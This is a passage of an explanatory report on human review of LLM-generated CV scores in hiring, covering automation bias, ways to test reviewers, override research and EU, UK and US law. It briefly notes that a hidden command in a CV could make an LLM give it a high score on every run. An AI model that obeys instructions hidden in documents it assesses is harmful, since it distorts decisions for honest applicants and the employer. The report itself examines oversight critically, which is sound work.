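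A confidence figure has to contain information, whatever its format. When an LLM outputs a confidence of "90%", it generates that number as text, just as it generates the score. Scoring the CV several times and showing the range gives the reviewer more concrete information, because it shows how much the score varies.

A range wouldn't expose either error in the haulage case. A hidden command can produce a high score on every run, and an LLM that never recognises the abbreviation will give the driver a low score every time. The range would be more useful around the cut-off. If the scores of the applicants ranked 15th to 30th overlap from one run to the next, their order means little, and the reviewer can spend 32 minutes reading those 16 CVs.

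### Asking for reasons and planting errors

If the software requires reviewers to give a reason for accepting a score as well as for overriding it, accepting no longer takes less work than overriding. But this doesn't guarantee that reviewers read the CV.

Kupfer and colleagues made some participants responsible for their decisions and led them to expect to explain them. This made no measurable difference, but the participants didn't have to write anything while choosing. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when responsible for its outcome. A question such as "Which line of the CV shows the licence?" may therefore work better than a general request to justify the choice.

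The evidence for asking reviewers why an AI suggestion might be wrong is more limited than it can appear. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that overreliance fell when people had to consider this, but the experiment it cites appears to be Buçinca and colleagues', in which none of the designs asked that question. *First Impressions* does cite a study on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

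For the applicant in fifth place, the reviewer would have to look for a licence that the CV doesn't list, which could reveal the error in half a minute. Asking for a reason for each of the 180 rejections would in theory protect the driver too, but it would take another 90 minutes. Reviewers would probably start pasting the same sentence or copying the LLM's summary long before they reached 150th place.

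An employer can check whether reviewers are reading the CVs by adding a few invented applicants with wrong scores and counting how many the reviewers correct. Kupfer and colleagues recommend this and suggest telling reviewers which errors they missed, because experiencing a failure may affect behaviour more than a warning does. Their experiment used planted errors only to measure performance, so it didn't test whether this feedback makes people more careful.

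A test with few invented applicants gives only a rough estimate of how often one reviewer corrects wrong scores. If a reviewer corrects four out of ten, their true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. If they correct 20 out of 50, the range is 26% to 55%. Most employers would need to combine results across reviewers or vacancies.

The invented CVs should include good ones with low scores, because a test that contains only inflated scores can't detect omission errors. Changing a real applicant's score would be unfair, since that person could lose an interview if the reviewer didn't notice the change. Employers could also give the same invented CV different names. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends checking whether reviewers defer to a system more for some groups or kinds of job than for others.

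Too many planted errors, particularly absurd ones, could push reviewers towards algorithm aversion. The employer also has to decide in advance what to do with a bad result. The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm.

### Reading CVs that scored low

The driver in 150th place needs someone to open the CV. To give that CV a chance of being read, the reviewer could read the top 40 CVs together with a random 20 of the other 160, in random order and without scores. The reviewer then doesn't know which CVs the LLM ranked low, so they can't anchor on a low rank and look for reasons to confirm it.

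Researchers don't seem to have tested sampling in hiring, so the case for it rests mainly on arithmetic. Reading 20 of the 160 CVs takes 40 minutes and gives the driver a one-in-eight chance of being in the sample. If the reviewer recognises a good applicant 80% of the time, the driver's overall chance of being picked out is 10%. Raising that chance to 50% would mean reading 100 CVs, which would take three hours and 20 minutes.

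Sampling is better at finding out whether the LLM misses good applicants at all. If 16 of the 160 are good, a random 20 will include at least one of them about 89% of the time. Finding none would be only weak reassurance, because as many as 20 of the 160 could still plausibly be good. Over ten similar vacancies, the employer would have 200 sampled CVs. If ten of those were good, the true share would probably be between 2% and 9%.

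Finding an error in the sample can also help applicants outside it. Suppose the reviewer finds another driver whose licence the LLM missed for the same reason. The employer can correct the list of abbreviations and score all 200 CVs again, which may move our driver up even if nobody has read that driver's CV. This works for errors with a common cause. Random low scores leave no such pattern, so the employer would have to rescore the CVs or read more of them to find those errors.

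Recruiters can also search the low-ranked CVs. A search for the licence and its usual abbreviations might find 15 people ranked below 40th, whose CVs would take half an hour to read. If the LLM's mistake concerns the licence, this is a far better use of time than reading a random sample, but it finds only the kinds of mistake that the recruiter thinks to look for.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, recruiters at Jobindex who searched the CV database manually produced lists with greater gender fairness than the AI's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. The comparison concerned gender, so it doesn't show that recruiters found better applicants. Those who deliberated more may also have differed in other ways.

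### When overrides make decisions worse

More checking usually means more overrides, and overriding a yes-or-no decision improves it only if the tool was wrong. Reviewers often override the tool when it is right. The published averages for Dell'Acqua's 85% accurate tool imply that only about 30% of recruiters' overrides were correct. For the HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' study, the figure was about 40%.

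The best evidence from real hiring comes from Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; journal version 2018). It studied 15 firms that employed people in low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The data covered about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 managers after testing began.

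They measured overrides by counting an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. They then divided the total by the largest number possible for that group of applicants. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average across all groups was 22%.

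Introducing the test made new employees stay about 25% longer. Turnover was high at these firms, where half of the jobs that had ended had lasted no more than 99 days. But managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. At locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above average, the test made new employees stay only 9% longer, instead of about 25%.

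Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers had good reasons to prefer particular red applicants by looking at applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired later. Yellows passed over in favour of a red stayed 12% longer than the red, and greens stayed 14% longer. Greens passed over in favour of a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, which could be chance. Among workers whose output the firms measured, the researchers also found no sign that managers were trading longer stays for higher productivity.

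The study has limits even for this kind of job. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so they would count hiring a yellow applicant as an exception even if every green applicant had declined an offer. Their results held in groups with enough greens to fill every job, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out. They also did not randomly assign managers to override more or less often. They warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

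The larger difference from a CV score is that the company behind the job test chose its questions by comparing applicants' answers with their later performance, while an employer that asks a general-purpose LLM for a score usually has no such evidence. The study is a good reason to be wary of overriding a test that has predicted performance in the same job, but it gives much less support for following an LLM's score that nobody has compared with later performance.

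Managers in that study may also have made exceptions for reasons ranging from solid information to personal preference. If a reviewer rejects the haulage applicant because the page shows no licence, someone else can check that reason in seconds, which they can't do if the reviewer rejected the applicant on instinct. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit exceptions or give managers more feedback on the people they hire, but acknowledge that limits may demoralise managers and waste useful knowledge. An employer that records the reason for each override can compare the results of overrides based on checkable reasons with those based on instinct, and restrict the second kind if they turn out badly.

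## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Suppose a recruiter at the haulage company opens a ranked list of 200 CVs and approves it an hour later. The top 20 applicants get interviews and the other 180 get rejections. That is 18 seconds per CV, close to the 20 seconds that Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent on each application without AI, so the speed alone doesn't prove that the CVs went unread. But few people would divide the hour evenly. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each of the first 30 CVs has no time left for the other 170.

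None of the laws below sets a minimum reading time. In the EU and the UK, the main issue is whether a person had real influence over the decision about each applicant. Under that test, the 170 unread rejections would probably count as automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. American rules mostly don't require a reviewer.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory text gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The article works as a ban, so applicants don't have to object first. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the law authorises it, or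 if the applicant explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder for employers to get around the word "solely" by having someone click "approve". Its 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who could not get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it weighted the data behind her credit score, and said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

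The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender, which would have to explain the decision, generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency wouldn't have to explain it.

A vendor that sends CV scores to employers is in a similar position. It is harder to say how much an employer must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. The Court gave no percentage and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), this factual finding made the score a decision. If the haulage company rejects practically everyone with a low score, its case matches that finding.

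However, a recruiter who reads all 200 CVs and agrees with the software could produce the same list. High agreement alone therefore doesn't show that the score determined the result, and the court didn't explain in its judgment how to tell the two recruiters apart. The GDPR requires the employer to demonstrate that it complies, so an employer with no record of what the recruiter looked at would be in a weak position.

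The judgment also assumes that the agency and the lender are each responsible for their own use of the data. If a vendor only processes CVs on the employer's instructions, or the recruiter pastes them into a chatbot, the employer is normally responsible for both the score and the decision. This narrows the gap that worried the Court, and the case depends more directly on whether the recruiter's approval was a real decision.

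Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has warned a company planning to use a tool that analyses, scores and ranks CVs. According to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*, the company had said that a person would always make the final decision. The AEPD replied that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the output has not determined in advance. In guidance published on 7 October 2026, it added that Article 22 may still apply if reviewers can't depart from the score. The warning was preventive, so it neither penalised the company nor found that it had broken the law. But it suggests that permission to disagree is not enough, because a recruiter who sees only a ranking has nothing on which to base an independent conclusion.

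Penalties so far provide less guidance. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that a European authority fined an online platform for deactivating accounts without human assessment, after 171 people complained. The company can still appeal. Because nobody reviewed those decisions, the case doesn't show how an authority would treat a recruiter who reviewed CV scores quickly. The article predicts that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to be sufficient.

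### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output.

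These duties mostly concern what the software allows a person to do. A dashboard could explain the score, warn about automation bias, link to every CV and provide an override button, and the recruiter could still approve 200 CVs in an hour without using any of these features. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act gives no figure.

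Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on suppliers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments in earlier sections support their concern. Warnings did little to improve reviewers' choices, and how much a recruiter can read depends on the workload the employer sets.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for rejecting job applicants, who get the general protection of Article 14.

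These duties will apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027, under a timetable changed in July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Until then, an applicant in the EU who objects to the 18-second review has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, an employer can make most hiring decisions by software alone if it applies the safeguards in the Act's *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

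The safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, but for now the best guide is draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, reviewers need the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. They must also consider the relevant data before the employer applies the decision. People who only helped design the tool don't count as reviewers.

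The regulator wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The regulator also tells employers to record how the reviewer took part.

ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example very close to the test case, in which a tool labels applicants red, amber or green. A manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator concludes that the manager has "rubber-stamped" the red rejections, which are therefore solely automated. In a second example, a recruiter goes through everyone's scores, profiles and answers, can also consult the CVs, and then decides about each applicant, which the regulator counts as meaningful involvement.

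At the haulage company, one list can therefore contain both kinds of decision. Of the 200 applicants, only the 30 whose CVs the recruiter read received human review. The regulator reports that it frequently saw evidence of this pattern, with managers unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The good driver in 150th place is among the other 170 applicants, so the British guidance covers the omission errors that the experiments on reliance could not measure.

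If the recruiter really opened all 200 CVs for 18 seconds each, the answer would be less clear. That may be long enough to check for a lorry licence, but it is hardly long enough to assess someone's career. The guidance sets no minimum length for a meaningful review.

The draft guidance would probably treat a decision as the employer's own if the software only applies a simple rule that the employer set in advance, such as rejecting applicants for a driving job who answer "no" when asked if they have a licence. The criteria for human involvement matter when an LLM assesses from a CV how well an applicant fits the job, because the software is then evaluating the person.

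An employer can also admit that its rejections are automated. The law firm DLA Piper expects many employers to do this, because genuinely reviewing every candidate will often be impractical (*UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment*, Technology's Legal Edge blog, 2026). Reading all 200 CVs properly would take most of a working day, but if ten rejected applicants ask for human intervention, reading their CVs takes 20 minutes.

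Under the second arrangement, the employer is honest about what happened, but only people who ask are helped. The driver knows that the CV mentions a licence but may not know that the software missed it, so much depends on how clearly the employer explains the rejection. A reviewer who can see the original score while handling the complaint could also be anchored by it.

Some employers already work this way, with or without the safeguards. The regulator cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely. Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) reports that the regulator has written to 16 organisations it considered likely to be breaking the rules, and that they have agreed to act on its recommendations.

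The guidance could still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and the regulator planned to publish a final version in the summer, but ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account. That code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

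### American rules and lawsuits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies if an employer uses a score or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, an employer does this only by relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

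The law applies if the recruiter approves the ranking without considering anything else. The employer must have an independent bias audit no more than a year old, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates in advance. The audit compares how the tool treats candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities. It doesn't test whether the recruiter catches errors, and the law doesn't require the recruiter to read a CV.

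An employer can use human review as a reason to treat the law as not applying to it. If it says its recruiters give the score no more weight than work experience, it can conclude that it doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can hardly check whether recruiters actually weigh the score that way. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it didn't apply to them.

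California's privacy regulator has a more demanding test. Its rules on automated decisions count a person's involvement only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves the ranking without opening a CV would fail because they have considered no other information. The employer would then have duties such as telling applicants about the tool beforehand. The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, and employers already using such tools must comply from 1 January 2027.

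Separate California civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply even when a human reviews the tool's output. They cover software that helps a person make an employment decision as well as software that makes the decision itself, and they require employers to keep the related data for four years.

Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, took a similar approach. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, and let people appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect, amid pressure for a narrower law, so the 2024 wording is not a reliable guide to an employer's current duties.

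Two lawsuits focus on the suppliers of the scores. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that software from Workday, a large supplier of HR systems, helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. Tech Times wrote in May 2026 that the case could expose the hiring practices of more than 10,000 companies.

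American discrimination law can hold an employer liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. The reviewer matters less in such a case than under Article 22. If the software ranks older drivers too low and the recruiter approves the list, the disadvantage remains. A careful review might reduce it, but an hour spent on 200 CVs would be evidence that the review was not careful.

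In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, the company behind Match Score. They argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that lets Americans see and dispute credit reports and background checks. The Act covers reports used as one factor in a hiring decision, so if the applicants are right, it would apply even where the recruiter reads every CV. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer would have to give them a copy. The driver could then see that the licence was missing and correct the record, which may be more useful than a recruiter's 18-second review.

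### Presence, authority and proof

The rules differ in what they require of a reviewer and in what follows if the review is only a formality:

| Rule | What it requires of the reviewer | The recruiter who approves 200 CVs in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision that the score has not determined in advance | Unread rejections are probably automated decisions |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 | Competence, authority to override and awareness of automation bias | The software could comply even if the review is poor |
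| UK law, under draft guidance | Authority, and real consideration of each applicant | Unread rejections are automated, and the safeguards apply |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Nothing | The audit duty applies if the score outweighs everything else |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Understanding, analysis of other information and authority | Approval from the ranking alone doesn't count |
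| US discrimination law | Nothing | The employer can be liable with or without a reviewer |

The European and British rules and California's privacy rules all require the human reviewer to have some form of authority, not just to be present, but employers can easily grant that authority on paper. None of these rules requires an employer to prove that its reviewers change outcomes. The British draft comes closest, since it calls for reviewers to have an actual impact and for employers to keep records.

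Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overriding good recommendations. An employer can get better evidence by testing whether reviewers correct known errors, as the previous section described. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check compliance with the AI Act, from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the haulage company's dashboard has an override button, but it would take an experiment to show whether the recruiter uses it when the score is wrong.

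### Whether nominal review is worse than none

Ben Green argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies still make a faulty algorithm easier to justify because its users can point to the person in charge. When something goes wrong, that person can be blamed, and the institution that chose the algorithm and the company that built it can avoid some of the blame.

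In the haulage case, the company sets a workload that leaves 18 seconds per CV, and the vendor's contract assigns all decisions to the customer. If the driver complains, both can say that a recruiter approved the rejection. The recruiter missed the error, and their approval makes it harder to hold anyone else responsible.

Green proposes that an institution should have to justify an algorithm before using it, including with evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan. He was writing about government, and that last step doesn't transfer easily to a private employer choosing hiring software. But an employer could still be required to test its reviewers before relying on them.

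Others have made similar criticisms of the AI Act. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, says there is no evidence that human oversight works. That is too strong, since the HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' experiment rejected about half of the wrong recommendations. But they would have done better by following the software every time, which gives some support to Green's first point.

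Regulators no longer accept nominal review, which is the best reply to the argument about blame. Under the British draft, the rules on automated decisions still apply when a recruiter merely rubber-stamps a score, so the employer gains no legal advantage from the approval. The SCHUFA judgment prevents some suppliers of scores from shifting responsibility to their customers. The GDPR also places its duties on the organisation that controls the data, usually the employer in hiring, rather than on the individual recruiter. An employer may still blame the recruiter internally, but that doesn't satisfy the regulator.

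This reply works only if someone can find out what the recruiter did. An applicant receives the same rejection whether the recruiter spent two minutes on the CV or never opened it, and the employer holds the records. Green's criticism therefore remains strong where regulators accept employers' descriptions of their own reviews, as largely happens in practice under New York's law.

The EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, announced on 11 November 2026 that its joint enforcement action for 2027 will cover automated tools for screening candidates. National authorities that choose to take part will examine both the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and applicants' right of access to their data. For the 200 CVs, they could ask for the dashboard's activity log, which might show how many the recruiter opened before approving the list.
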